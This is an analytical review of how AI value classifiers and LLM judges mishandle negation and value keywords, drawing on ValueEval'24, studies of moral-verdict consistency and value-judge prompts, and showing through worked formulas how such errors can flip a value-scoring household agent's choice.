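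The guess is wrong for three of the five. The formula for the value score, P(promotes) − P(harms), shows why it fails for negated harm. Multiplying the score by −1 swaps the two probabilities, so if a classifier is 95% sure that endangering visitors harms security, the swap makes it 95% sure that not endangering them promotes security. But not endangering people is ordinary behavior and usually doesn't promote security. Most of the probability should move to "neither", which leaves a score near 0. A slightly positive score might be fair if, say, someone had ordered the guard to endanger the visitors.

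Even plain negation doesn't always reverse the score. It does here because protecting people is a guard's job, but if a passing florist did not protect the visitors, the score should be close to 0.

Double negatives vary in strength. "Did not fail to protect" means the guard protected the visitors, but a bridge that is "not unsafe" sounds less safe than a "safe" one, so +0.5 could be the right score for "not unsafe". Failure verbs such as "neglected", "forgot" and "refused" test whether a model can recognize negation without the word "not". "Neglected to" also implies a duty, which could justify a lower score than "did not".

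Negation outside the relevant clause is a familiar problem for software that works out which conditions a doctor's note rules out. *Negation detection in Dutch clinical texts* (2022) lists it among the errors such systems make, giving the example "no further investigation of weight loss", which negates the investigation and not the weight loss. Sometimes the grammar doesn't settle what is negated. "He did not protect the visitors because he was paid to" can mean that he left them unprotected, or that he protected them for some other reason.

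A single average over these edits would be misleading, as two very crude models show. One ignores negation and always keeps the original score. It gets two of the five edits right, double negation and negation in another clause. The other reverses the sign of the score whenever it finds "not". It gets only plain negation right, so it has the lower average even though it responds to negation. A negation test should therefore report each kind of edit separately, and take the expected scores from readers instead of a formula.

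### What a model trained on presence can't learn

Published negation tests of value classifiers are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from ValueEval'24, where teams had to predict polarity as well as presence. Touché gave each value separate labels for "attained", if what the sentence describes helps to fulfil the value, and "constrained", if it thwarts it. *Overview of Touché 2024* (Kiesel, Çöltekin and colleagues, 2024) reports that the polarity was unclear in only 0.2% of cases. The previous year's data also had a stance label, but it records whether an argument's premise supports its conclusion (Touché, *Human Value Detection 2023*, 2023), not whether a value is fulfilled or thwarted.

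Many systems merge the two labels into one for presence. Their training target is then

P(present) = P(attained) + P(constrained)

Suppose the correct probabilities for "The guard protected the visitors" are 0.90 for attained and 0.05 for constrained, and the reverse for "The guard did not protect the visitors". A presence model predicts the sum, which is 0.95 in both cases, so the best possible presence model gives both sentences the same output. Its training doesn't reward it for detecting "not". It may still represent the negation internally because of its pretraining, but its output can't show this.

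The same goes for prompts. In *Eric Fromm at Touché*, Mishra and Morren (2024) prompted language models to return 1 if a text relates to a value and 0 if it doesn't. A model that understood negation perfectly should return 1 for both sentences about the guard. This becomes a keyword error only if somebody later takes the 1 to mean that the text promotes the value.

### Scores for attained and constrained

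The systems that did predict polarity used different methods. Yunis (2024), in *Arthur Schopenhauer at Touché 2024*, trained a model to predict one polarity for the whole sentence, without giving it the value as input. Yeste, Coll-Ardanuy and Rosso (2024), in *Philo of Alexandria at Touché*, first detected the values, then gave a second model the sentence and the name of one value. Legkas, Christodoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Hierocles of Alexandria at Touché*, trained some models on 19 presence labels and others on all 38 combinations of value and polarity. The organisers' BERT baseline and Team Edward Said also used the 38 combinations.

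| System | Polarity prediction | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Yunis | One per sentence | 0.83 |
| Team Edward Said | One per value | 0.83 |
| Yeste and colleagues | One per value, given its name | 0.82 |
| BERT, the organisers' baseline | One per value | 0.81 |
| Legkas and colleagues, 38 labels | One per value | 0.77 |
| Mishra and Morren | None | 0.70 |
| Legkas and colleagues, 19 labels | None | 0.68–0.69 |
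| Random guessing | Random | 0.52 |

It looks odd that systems with no polarity prediction score about 0.7. The likely explanation is that the score rewards a constant answer. If it is the F1 for "attained", as the rules suggest, then random guessing has a recall of 0.5 and a precision of p, the share of cases that are attained. Its F1 is

p / (p + 0.5) = 0.52, so p = 0.54

Answering "attained" every time would score 2p / (1 + p) = 0.70, where p is the share of cases in which "attained" is correct. Touché told teams that were predicting only presence to enter 0 for "constrained" throughout, which has the same effect. The effective baseline is therefore 0.70, which makes 0.83 less impressive than it looks. If precision and recall are both 0.83, the polarity is wrong in about 18 of every 100 cases.

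Those cases include only values that are truly in the sentence, so when a system wrongly detects security, for example, the polarity it assigns doesn't count towards this score. The best F1 for detecting the values was 0.39, so a signed score in real use would contain many more errors.

Legkas and colleagues were the best at detecting values but scored below the BERT baseline on polarity in English. File format may explain this more than language does, because they converted their outputs to zeros and ones. Whenever their model missed a value, both polarity columns presumably contained 0, so neither was larger. Their lowest polarity scores, 0.22 and 0.25, are for humility, which the same models never detected correctly.

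Yunis tied for first place with a model that can't give two values in the same sentence opposite polarities. It must get at least one wrong in a sentence like "The town cancelled its old festival to keep the crowds safe", which constrains tradition and attains security. This had little effect on its score, because about 94% of the sentences have at most one value. But the tie suggests that a sentence's general tone (good news or bad) may be enough to predict most of the polarity labels. Tone would be a poor guide for a sentence like "The guard did not endanger the visitors".

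Some of the sentences do require understanding negation. In one of Yunis's examples, relatives of people killed in Northern Ireland's Troubles "campaign for justice", and the label is attained. In another, a speaker had hoped for justice for dead family members, but "that hasn't happened", and the label is constrained. Both examples contain the word "justice", and the negation in the second is in a different clause from that word. "Attained" also covers things that should happen, so the first example gets that label although justice hasn't come. These labels therefore don't translate directly into the +1 and −1 of a value score.

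Nobody can tell from the overall scores how the systems did on sentences like these. Neither Yunis nor Legkas and colleagues report results for negated sentences, and the difficulties Legkas and colleagues discuss are mainly rare values and differences between languages. Kiesel and colleagues note that most teams concentrated on detecting values and that polarity prediction probably has room to improve. The organisers didn't release the test labels, but they could sort the test sentences by type of negation and count each system's errors. Anyone else could run a similar check on the labelled validation sentences, as long as the system hadn't trained on them.

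### Moral verdicts on "should" and "should not"

*Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) tests negation much more directly, using moral verdicts by language models. It gave 16 models 14 dilemmas, two each from medicine, finance, law, the military, business, education and science. In one, a repairman can't afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has just worked in a store that would be easy to rob. The models had to agree or disagree with a proposal about what he should do.

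Each dilemma came with four proposals. Two differ only in the word "not" ("They should rob the store" and "They should not rob the store"). The other two also mention the goal ("They should save their daughter even if it means they must rob the store" and "They should not save their daughter if it means they must rob the store"). This second pair differs in more than the negation, and hardly anyone would say the last sentence. Each model was to answer each proposal 30 times, for a planned total of 26,880 answers.

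Elkins and Chun count an answer as endorsing the action if the model agrees with a positive proposal or disagrees with a negative one. If P is the share of endorsing answers for one phrasing, the Negation Sensitivity Index (NSI) is

NSI = highest P − lowest P

over the phrasings compared. A model whose view of the robbery doesn't depend on the phrasing scores 0, and a complete reversal scores 1. This is a different kind of test from the sentences about the guard. "Did not protect" changes what happened, so a value score should change, while "should not rob" leaves the situation alone and changes only the question.

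The table shows average endorsement rates by model type. The small models have 1 to 4 billion parameters and are free to download.

| Proposal | Small open-weight | US commercial | Chinese-origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should do it | 24% | 25% | 37% |
| Should not do it | 77% | 34% | 21% |
| Should pursue the goal even if it means doing it | 31% | 32% | 39% |
| Should not pursue the goal if it means doing it | 100% | 57% | 44% |

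Across all four phrasings, the NSI of individual models ranged from 0.64 to 0.86 for small models, 0.18 to 0.71 for US models and 0.21 to 0.36 for Chinese-origin models. Random variation alone would produce an NSI above 0, but all 16 models scored higher than Elkins and Chun expected from it. The average NSI was 0.65 for finance and 0.36 for medicine, though two dilemmas per field are too few to support a firm conclusion about the difference.

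Small models disagreed with "should not" 77% of the time, but this doesn't mean that they recommended robbery when told not to rob. Someone can reject a prohibition because they think the act is permissible, without thinking that anyone should do it. Treating disagreement with a prohibition as endorsement of the act repeats the "score times minus one" mistake, so Elkins and Chun treat their rates as upper bounds.

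Two trained annotators also read 198 of the answers together with the models' explanations. Of the 102 answers counted as endorsements, 39 weren't really endorsements, and in 25 of those the explanation opposed the action. After adjusting for the make-up of the sample, genuine support was 34% for "should" and 26% for "should not", a much smaller gap than the small models' 24% and 77%. These estimates average over all types of model and come from a small sample, but they suggest that much of the swing comes from forcing a one-word answer and then interpreting it too strongly.

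If a model is consistent, its rates of agreement with the "should" and "should not" versions of a proposal add up to about 100%. In the raw answers, they add up to 92% for the US models, 116% for the Chinese-origin models, and 46% for the small models. The small models agreed with each version about a quarter of the time, as if they had ignored the word "not".

Elkins and Chun favor the explanation that the models use a keyword shortcut, in which a word like "rob" determines the verdict and the negation isn't fully processed. But answering "disagree" to everything would produce the same totals. Some dilemmas also fit the keyword explanation badly. On the robbery dilemma, the small models agreed with "should" 52% of the time and "should not" 0%, whereas a model that ignored "not" would agree equally often with both.

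In another dilemma, a soldier must decide whether to fire on a building that probably shelters both terrorists and civilians. The small models' endorsement rate was 100% for both "should" and "should not". By Elkins and Chun's formula, this means that the models agreed with "should fire" and disagreed with "should not fire". Those answers are consistent, although Elkins and Chun present them as a case of ignored negation.

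The US models gave stranger results on the robbery, disagreeing with "should not rob" 98% of the time but always agreeing that the repairman should not save his daughter if it meant robbing the store. These answers conflict so sharply that a data error seems worth ruling out.

### Do newer models handle negation better?

The study partly supports the view that this is a problem of small or old models. Agreement with "should" and agreement with "should not" added up to within about one point of 100% for GLM-4.6 and Grok 4.1 with reasoning, and within six points for GPT-5.1. Turning on reasoning lowered Grok 4.1's NSI from 0.47 to 0.20. The answer format put the decision before the explanation, so a model without reasoning had to answer immediately, as most value classifiers do.

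But newer or larger models aren't reliably steadier. GPT-5.2 had an NSI of 0.37, compared with 0.18 for GPT-5.1, although the margins of error overlap. Claude Haiku 4.5, a commercial model, scored 0.71, higher than one of the small open-weight models. Size explained only about a quarter of the variation in scores. Randomness in the answers doesn't seem to cause the unsteadiness, because the NSI rose when Elkins and Chun made seven of the models answer as deterministically as possible.

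Other recent results are mixed too. Elkins and Chun cite Thunder-NUBench, a 2026 benchmark on which language models often failed to tell a sentence's true negation from similar-looking alternatives. *NegT2IBench* (2026) tests whether image generators follow prompts like "a non-wooden bench", and the models that judged the images gave verdicts that depended on wording. Neither benchmark involves values, and developers have since released stronger models than the ones Elkins and Chun tested.

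A current reasoning model, asked for a signed value score, can probably handle "did not protect". Its performance on the other edits is less certain. Elkins and Chun didn't test verbs like "refused" or nested forms like "failed to not", and their task, agreeing or disagreeing with a proposal, doesn't show whether a model would score "did not endanger" near 0. The improvement in reasoning models also doesn't extend to the smaller fine-tuned classifiers that most ValueEval'24 teams used, which would need their own negation test.

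## Language models as value judges: naming a value and acting on it

A researcher can prompt a large language model with definitions of the values and a rating scale instead of training a value classifier on labelled examples. Researchers call a model used this way an LLM judge. For example, Poole and Jahanbakhsh had GPT-4o-mini rate pieces of advice on all nineteen of Schwartz's values, from 1 ("not like this concept at all") to 6 ("very much like this concept").

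A language model prompted with value definitions never trains on ValueNet, so it can't pick up that dataset's keyword rules. Researchers can also correct a recurring error by rewriting a definition, which is much cheaper than collecting new labels. But the model still has word associations from pretraining, and the definitions give it new keywords to match. If the definition of security includes "safety", any text containing "safety" resembles the definition, even one about disabling a safety alarm.

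### A judge compared with trained classifiers

*Value Lens* (De la Cruz Fernández, Karanik and Ossowski, 2025) tested a judge on sentences that human annotators had labelled. It used Llama 4 Scout, an openly available language model, for every step. The model first wrote descriptions of the nineteen values based on two articles on Schwartz's theory, and experts corrected these and added examples. The model then looked for the values in 7,600 texts from the ValueEval'24 collection. The table pools the results for all the values.

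| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value Lens | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| A trained BERT classifier | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.31 |

The judge found nearly twice as many of the annotators' labels as BERT did, but three out of four of the values it reported were wrong. The best trained system in the competition, by Legkas and colleagues, did better than either. Its published F1 scores average 0.36 over the nineteen values, compared with 0.30 for Value Lens, although the two sets of scores may come from different sentences.

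One would expect low precision from a model that counts mentions of a value. However, the prompt's instructions were to find explicit or implicit references to each value, which partly amounts to counting mentions. The model may also have assigned values more readily than the annotators, who found none in about half of the collection's sentences.

The results for single values also leave it unclear whether the judge relies on keywords. Value Lens did best on protecting nature (0.69) and tradition (0.54), and it beat the system by Legkas and colleagues on both. DeBERTa, a much smaller trained model, also does best on these two values, which have distinctive vocabularies. The judge may rely on the same words, or these values may just be easy to recognise.

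Finally, the model rated how strongly each text supports or resists each value. De la Cruz Fernández and colleagues told it to use evidence such as emphasis, emotional tone, repetition and placement. A brochure that repeats "safety" on every line could therefore score as strong support for security. They report no accuracy figures for these ratings.

### Warnings against counting names

In their prompt, Poole and Jahanbakhsh tell the judge never to raise a value's score just because a text names that value. A text that only names a value should usually get a 1 or 2. For instance, "this supports benevolence" doesn't count as evidence unless the advice recommends caring for or helping particular people.

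The researchers had good reason to worry that a model could make its advice look suitable by repeating the names of a user's values, since most of the advice came from models they had steered towards those values. They told these models not to state the names, so the judge's rule may rarely have applied.

The rule also covers only value names, like "security", and their close variants. It isn't clear whether "safety" counts as a close variant, and "family" and "money" almost certainly don't, so a judge could follow the rule perfectly and still give any text about a family a high score for benevolence.

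In one experiment in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, a judge compares two responses and picks the one that expresses a value more strongly. Its prompt includes a broader warning to analyse "underlying intent and behaviors, not surface keywords".

Neither paper seems to have measured the effect of its warning. Both compared their judges with people, but the judges had the warnings throughout, so the results reflect the whole prompt. In the experiment by Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 51 participants and the judge rated the same advice, and the 3,060 pairs of ratings had a correlation of 0.48. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, GPT-4o-mini agreed with three annotators 91.5% of the time on 300 items. The warnings show that the researchers expected models to mistake naming a value for acting on it, but not how often models do so.

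A researcher could easily measure the effect by taking some pieces of advice, adding a sentence that names a value, and running the judge with and without the rule. The table gives invented scores for benevolence on the six-point scale.

| Advice | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Repaint the kitchen | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Repaint the kitchen. "This reflects benevolence." | 3.0 | 1.7 |
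| Stay home and nurse your brother | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Stay home and nurse your brother. "This reflects benevolence." | 5.7 | 4.6 |

Naming the value in the kitchen advice adds 1.5 points without the rule and only 0.2 with it, so the rule removes most of the error. But the rule also lowers the score in the last row, which should have stayed high. A model instructed to discount a word may give lower scores to texts that use it appropriately, and a test without that row would not reveal this problem.

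There is slight evidence that judges respond to cues people don't notice. When Poole and Jahanbakhsh used prompting to steer advice towards a user's values, the correlation between the judge's scores and the user's own priorities rose from 0.13 to 0.37. People rated the targeted values only about 0.2 points higher in the steered advice than in the ordinary advice. These measures differ, so the comparison is loose, but part of the rise in correlation could come from wording that affects the judge and hardly affects readers. However, the judge agreed with people slightly better on the steered advice (0.51) than on the ordinary advice (0.44), which would be unlikely if the steering had mostly added misleading words.

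### Detecting a value first, then its stance

*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* uses a two-stage judge, ValueJudge, to separate a value's relevance from its polarity. First, GPT-4.1-mini lists which of Schwartz's ten values are present in a piece of advice. Then GPT-4.1 scores the advice's stance on each listed value: +1 if the recommendation acts on the value, −1 if it goes against the value, and 0 if the text discusses the value without committing either way.

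In the second stage, the model can give a score of 0 to a value that the advice only mentions. For example, advice to weigh one's own aspirations against other people's expectations gets 0 for self-direction, while advice to follow one's own judgement even if others disagree gets +1. In the first stage, a value counts as present only if removing it would change the recommendation, and the model should leave out any value it is less than 80% sure about.

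However, the same prompt contains what look like keyword rules. One tip for detecting tradition is to look for mentions of "history", "culture" or "modesty". "Ask about the company's culture before you accept the job" contains one of these words but has nothing to do with tradition. The stricter instructions might prevent a model from labeling it as tradition, but the tip makes that error more likely.

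One of the prompt's worked examples has a similar problem. The text mentions a worry about safety but describes the advice as really being about honesty with your family. The answer provided is benevolence alone, which shows that mentioning safety isn't enough to justify the security label. But under the researchers' definition, benevolence applies only to advice that puts a close person's welfare first, and being honest with someone doesn't necessarily do that. "Family" is the most obvious link to benevolence, so the example may correct one keyword error while encouraging another.

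ValueJudge's labels agreed with those of human annotators with a kappa of about 0.62, compared with about 0.81 between two humans. The exact figures are a little uncertain, because the main text and the appendix give different sample sizes for the judge (240 and 160) and different kappas for how well the humans agreed on which values were present (0.75 and 0.81). To turn these kappas into shares of labels, suppose two raters would agree on half of the labels by chance:

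share of labels that agree = 0.5 + 0.5 × kappa

ValueJudge would then agree with people on 81% of labels, and people would agree with each other on about 90%. With ten values per text, the judge would differ from the annotators on almost two. Nobody has broken these differences down by whether a misleading keyword was present.

### Stated values and the advice that follows

ValueJudge tested whether language models act on the values they claim to hold. The researchers collected 4,941 everyday dilemmas, rewritten to avoid naming any values. For each dilemma, a model first said whether advice to the user should encourage each of the ten values, discourage it or stay neutral. It then gave advice, either immediately or after four steps of written reasoning, and ValueJudge scored the advice.

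The table gives the macro-F1 between stated values and scored advice on a sample of 500 dilemmas. A score of 1 would be a perfect match.

| Model | Immediate advice | After reasoning | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The matches are better than chance but far from perfect, and for three of the four models, reasoning made them slightly worse. The paper concludes that models often endorse a value and then fail to act on it. ("Acting" here means giving advice, since nobody carries it out.)

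Some of this gap probably comes from the judge. ValueJudge is prompted to leave out values when in doubt, and the comparison treats any value it doesn't report as neutral. Suppose a model marks five values as ones to encourage and its advice serves all five, but the judge reports only three. Precision for "encourage" is then 1 and recall is 0.6, which gives an F1 of 0.75 even though there is no gap. Short advice also can't give weight to every value a model would endorse when asked about each one separately.

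The results for individual values fit this explanation. GPT-4o often endorses benevolence and self-direction, but its advice matches its stated position on either value hardly better than chance. The detection prompt includes specific warnings against overusing these two values. Under the prompt, being nice isn't enough to count as benevolence, and making a choice isn't enough to count as self-direction. GPT-4o does better on tradition, one of the two values with a keyword tip. The researchers instead suggest that models state more balanced views on tradition, which may well be part of the explanation. Running the judge again without the warnings and the tip would show how much they affect the results.

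The paper also compares the reasoning with the final advice. GPT-4o's reasoning often mentions stimulation, power and achievement, but the advice leaves them out. The researchers suspect that later training has taught models to prefer socially acceptable answers. But a keyword-sensitive judge could produce the same pattern. The prompt gives the model definitions of the values, so its reasoning may well name them ("this offers novelty and achievement"), while the advice only recommends an action. If the judge finds values more easily when a text names them, they will seem to disappear between the reasoning and the advice.

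Errors by the judge probably don't explain the whole gap, though. The researchers had a second system rewrite the advice until ValueJudge scored it closer to the stated values. In blind comparisons, people thought the rewritten advice matched those values better about two-thirds of the time, excluding ties, so the judge's scores reflect something that people can see too.

### Which values do models confuse?

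*Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* tests only whether models can recognize values. Each of 21 language models read 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of Schwartz's ten values, and ranked the three values that each text most clearly expressed. One model often gave unusable answers, so most of the analysis covers the other 20. Their first choice was correct 68.3% of the time, and the best model, Gemma-4-26B, reached 85.9%. The correct value was in their top three 89.2% of the time.

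The paper compares the errors with a random baseline. For each model, the researchers shuffled the wrong answers among the texts it had misclassified, keeping the number of errors for each value and the number of times the model wrongly gave each label. This controls for a model's tendency to overuse a label such as "benevolence". In the real data, 50.9% of the wrong answers were neighbours of the correct value in Schwartz's circle, compared with 24.4% after shuffling. The table lists four of the most common confusions.

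| Correct value | Wrong answer | How often | How often in reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Stimulation | Hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |

All four pairs are neighbours on the circle, so the errors follow Schwartz's theory fairly well. But neighbouring values also tend to share vocabulary. Texts about helping refugees and about helping a sister may both contain "help" and "care". The paper attributes the errors to shifts in meaning, but the researchers didn't test whether shared words could explain them.

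The circle can't explain why three of these confusions run almost entirely in one direction, because the distance between two values, such as universalism and benevolence, is the same both ways. Vocabulary might explain it. If texts about universalism often contain words of kindness, while texts about benevolence rarely mention equality or humanity, a model that relied on these words would mistake universalism for benevolence much more often than the reverse.

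The labels may also have caused errors, because the prompt listed the names of the values without defining them. In everyday English, "benevolence" means goodwill towards anyone, whereas Schwartz restricts it to people one is close to. A model that calls help for strangers benevolent may have understood the text correctly but taken the label in its ordinary sense. If so, the misleading keyword was in the prompt, and adding definitions should remove many of the errors. The human annotators were less likely to make this mistake because they had a guide with definitions and examples.

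The models also differ far more than the averages suggest. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B labelled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence. SOLAR-10.7B labelled 71% of the hedonism texts as stimulation, while Granite-3.3-8B labelled 66% of the stimulation texts as hedonism. Vocabulary shared by hedonism and stimulation can't by itself explain these opposite errors, so each model's preference for certain labels probably matters too.

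A simple experiment would help separate these explanations. The researchers have released the texts and every model's answers, so someone could train a classifier that only counts words on part of the collection and see which errors it makes on the rest. If it also mislabeled universalism as benevolence but rarely the reverse, words alone would be enough to produce the pattern. If it confused quite different pairs of values, the explanation based on meaning would look much stronger.

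### How clear are the test texts?

Modern judges probably use context far better than the BERT-style models trained on value data in 2021. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* gives an example. Someone asks how to stop measuring their self-worth by their productivity, and the answer tells them that their value doesn't depend on their achievements. GPT-4o-mini classified this answer as not expressing achievement. It classified another answer, which recommends highlighting one's "achievements" to get a raise, as expressing it. A word counter would have trouble telling the two apart by the word "achievements". The examples were chosen as illustrations, so they don't show how often the judge gets such cases right. Results on negation also suggest that the newest reasoning models handle context better than small ones do.

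But the texts in these tests may be easier than the ones models judge in actual use. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* kept only texts for which two language models agreed on the main value, which cut 43,165 candidates to 14,516. It then took the highest-scoring texts for each value, up to a limit per source. One text says that people must study and gain knowledge on their own, which comes close to naming self-direction. The labels in the prompt were in English and the texts in Russian, so models couldn't match identical words, but they could match a word to its translation.

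This selection also makes the models' accuracy harder to compare with people's. Individual annotators chose the reference label 78.1% of the time, less often than Gemma-4-26B did. But the reference labels came from language models, so a person who disagreed with them for a good reason would still be marked wrong. The task also didn't test polarity, so a model could do very well without distinguishing texts that support a value from texts that attack it.

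The researchers drew the validation samples for GPT-4o-mini and ValueJudge from models' ordinary answers, where misleading keywords are probably rare. High agreement with people on such samples can therefore hide keyword errors, just as a high score on any ordinary test set can.

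## What keyword errors do to agents that choose actions by value score

A single misread keyword can change the decision of an agent that uses a value classifier to choose its actions, even though the same error hardly changes the average when a researcher uses the classifier to describe thousands of Reddit posts.

Most agents of this kind follow the same scheme. The agent lists some candidate actions, and a value classifier scores each action on every value. The agent then weights the scores by its user's value priorities and takes the action with the highest total:

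total = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

where s is the action's score on a value and w is the weight the user gives that value.

Suppose an alarm goes off while a family is watching a film, and their household robot has to respond. The family gives security a weight of 0.9 and happiness 0.6. The last row of the table shows what happens if the word "safety" misleads the classifier.

| Action | Security | Happiness | Total |
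|---|---|---|---|
| Check the boiler | +0.6 | −0.2 | +0.42 |
| Switch off the safety alarm so the film can go on | −0.8 | +0.6 | −0.36 |
| The same action, with security misread | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.54 |

The robot checks the boiler when the scores are correct, but switches off the alarm when given the misread score, even though the classifier still rates checking the boiler as much better for security. Switching off the alarm scores high enough on happiness that the error only had to remove its security penalty. Any security score above about +0.07 would have led the robot to choose it.

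*Bridging Values and Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents ValuePlanner, a simulated household agent designed to score changes in the world instead of descriptions. It adds up weighted gains on seven values adapted from Schwartz's, where a gain is a measurable change such as a cleaner room. Keywords wouldn't matter if the agent could measure these changes directly, but a language model chooses the agent's goals by reasoning about the gains they would bring, and it reads the names of objects and states to do so. A goal that refers to an object called "safety_alarm" would still contain the keyword "safety".

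### ValuePilot's choice rule

ValuePilot, Luo and colleagues' system trained on scenarios written by GPT-4, uses a more elaborate version of the scheme. It converts the text of a scenario and its actions into vectors with the encoder of T5, a fairly small language model. An attention layer relates the parts of the text to one another, and a small network turns the averaged result into six scores between −1 and +1, one per value. The scenario and each action get separate sets of scores.

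These scores are within 0.2 of the reference 66.7% of the time and within 0.05 only 40% of the time, with an average error of 0.19. These figures are weak evidence of how well a model scores harmful actions, because most of the scenario scores in the dataset are positive. A model could misjudge many of the harms and still have a fairly low average error.

Next, ValuePilot transforms the user's preferences. The user rates each value's importance p from 0 to 1, and the formula pushes ratings away from the middle:

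p′ = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(p − 0.5)))

A rating of 0.5 stays at 0.5, while 0.6 becomes 0.73 and 0.9 becomes 0.98. ValuePilot then measures how well an action's score s matches the preference and mixes the match with the score itself:

match = 1 − | |s| − p′ |

adjusted score = 0.3 × match + 0.7 × s

The inner absolute value bars in the match formula remove the sign of s, so an action that strongly harms a value the user cares about gets the same match as one that strongly serves it. The table shows the result for a user who gives a value the highest rating.

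| Score from the network | Match | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| +1.0 | 0.99 | +1.00 |
| +0.5 | 0.51 | +0.50 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| −0.5 | 0.51 | −0.20 |
| −1.0 | 0.99 | −0.40 |

Benefits keep their full size, but harms shrink to 40% of their size. In effect, the match term gives credit for relevance regardless of polarity, much as a keyword shortcut does. "Switch off the safety alarm" gets this credit even if the network scores the sentence correctly. If the word "safety" also inflates the network's score, that error adds to the first.

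The match term can't reverse the order of two actions on a single value, because the signed score's weight of 0.7 always outweighs the match's 0.3. But when the agent trades one value against another, a harm to security counts for less than it should against a gain in happiness.

ValuePilot also multiplies each adjusted score by a factor that depends on the scenario:

factor = 1 / (1 + e^(−|scenario score|))

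The scenario score in this formula has been mixed with preferences in the same way. The factor ranges from 0.5 to 0.73, so a keyword in the scenario can increase a value's influence by up to 46%. This effect is fairly mild and applies equally to all actions.

Finally, ValuePilot ranks the actions with PROMETHEE, a method from decision analysis that compares options in pairs. For each value, action A gets a share of the comparison with action B,

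share = 1 / (1 + e^(−(A's score − B's score)))

and B gets the remainder. ValuePilot multiplies the shares by the transformed preferences p′ and adds them up over the values. An action's final score is its average result against the others minus their average result against it.

### The alarm under ValuePilot's rule

The table shows the results of these formulas for the two actions for the alarm, using the family's weights as ratings and an assumed network score of +0.5 for the scenario on both values. With that score, the factors are 0.62 for security and 0.64 for happiness.

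| | Check the boiler | Switch off the alarm | Switch off the alarm, misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security, from the network | +0.60 | −0.80 | +0.20 |
| Security, adjusted | +0.61 | −0.31 | +0.21 |
| Security, after scenario scaling | +0.38 | −0.20 | +0.13 |
| Happiness, from the network | −0.20 | +0.60 | +0.60 |
| Happiness, adjusted | 0.00 | +0.68 | +0.68 |
| Happiness, after scenario scaling | 0.00 | +0.44 | +0.44 |

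With correct scores, checking the boiler gets 64% of the comparison on security and 39% on happiness. Weighted by preferences of 0.98 for security and 0.73 for happiness, its total is 0.92, against 0.80 for switching off the alarm. With the misread score, the total for checking the boiler falls to 0.84, against 0.87 for switching off the alarm, so the robot switches off the alarm.

ValuePilot's rule can also choose badly when every score is correct. Suppose the only alternative to switching off the alarm is to water the plants, which scores 0 on both values. Watering the plants has the higher total under the simple weighted sum (0 against −0.36), but ValuePilot's rule selects switching off the alarm (0.88 against 0.84) because the match term removes most of the penalty for harming security. Without the match term, the rule selects watering the plants. These results follow from the printed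 formulas, and the software may differ from them.

### How well ValuePilot matches people's choices

Luo and colleagues compared ValuePilot's rankings with people's. They gave 40 people a questionnaire with eleven everyday scenarios, each followed by four to six possible actions. The participants rated how much each of the six values mattered to them, practised on three scenarios and then rated the values again. For each scenario, they marked which values each action represented and ranked the actions by how willing they would be to take them.

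ValuePilot and several language models received the same ratings and produced their own rankings. One measure is how often the model's first choice was also the person's. The other compares the top d actions in the two rankings for every d and averages the overlap. For n actions in random order, the expected overlap is

(n + 1) / 2n

which averages about 60% over the eleven scenarios. A random first choice would be right about 21% of the time.

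| Method | Overlap of rankings | Same first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 60% | 21% |
| ValuePilot, action scores only | 60.2% | 32.3% |
| ValuePilot, without preference weights | 61.1% | 31.8% |
| ValuePilot, without the match term | 68.9% | 43.5% |
| ValuePilot, without scenario scaling | 70.0% | 43.6% |
| ValuePilot, complete | 73.2% | 46.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, the best language model tested | 66.6% | 34.8% |

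ValuePilot's 73% is less impressive when compared with chance, but ValuePilot is still clearly ahead of GPT-4o-mini. Most of its success depends on the preferences. Without them, its rankings overlap with people's rankings hardly more than random rankings would, although its first choices are still better than chance.

The number of people behind these results is uncertain. According to the appendix, screening the questionnaires for "rationality" left data from 10 people. If the results come from those 10, there are only 110 first choices, and ValuePilot's lead over GPT-4o-mini is 12 or 13 of them. The screening used the participants' own markings of which values each action represented, and it may have favoured people whose choices followed their stated values. That would help any method that assumes people choose that way. Luo and colleagues don't give the exact criterion.

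The match term seems to help, even though it ignores whether an action supports or harms a value. It adds about four points to the overlap of rankings and nearly three to the agreement on first choices, though the second gain is within the margin of error. The questions help explain this, since most of the actions are pleasant or harmless, like making dinner together or going for a walk in the park. When few options seriously harm a value, relevance is a good guide to what someone will like, and ignoring the sign does little damage. The 0.3 weight came from "empirical testing", and if that used the same questionnaires, the reported gain is probably too high.

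Several action descriptions include the name of the value the action serves. One begins "For fairness, you suggest that everyone vote", and another aims to "enhance family intimacy" with a riddle game. None of the 54 descriptions seems to name a value that the action harms. A model that relied on these words would therefore do well, and the study can't distinguish it from a model that understood what the actions would do.

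### How choosing the maximum magnifies rare errors

Suppose an agent chooses among ten actions, one good and nine worse. Each worse action has a 5% chance of containing a phrase that lifts its score above the good action's. If the nine errors are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is

1 − (1 − 0.05)⁹ = 0.37

The classifier misjudges only one in twenty of the worse actions, but the agent makes a bad choice more than a third of the time. The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

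| Chance of an inflated winning score | 1 worse action | 4 worse actions | 9 worse actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 5% | 5% | 19% | 37% |
| 10% | 10% | 34% | 61% |

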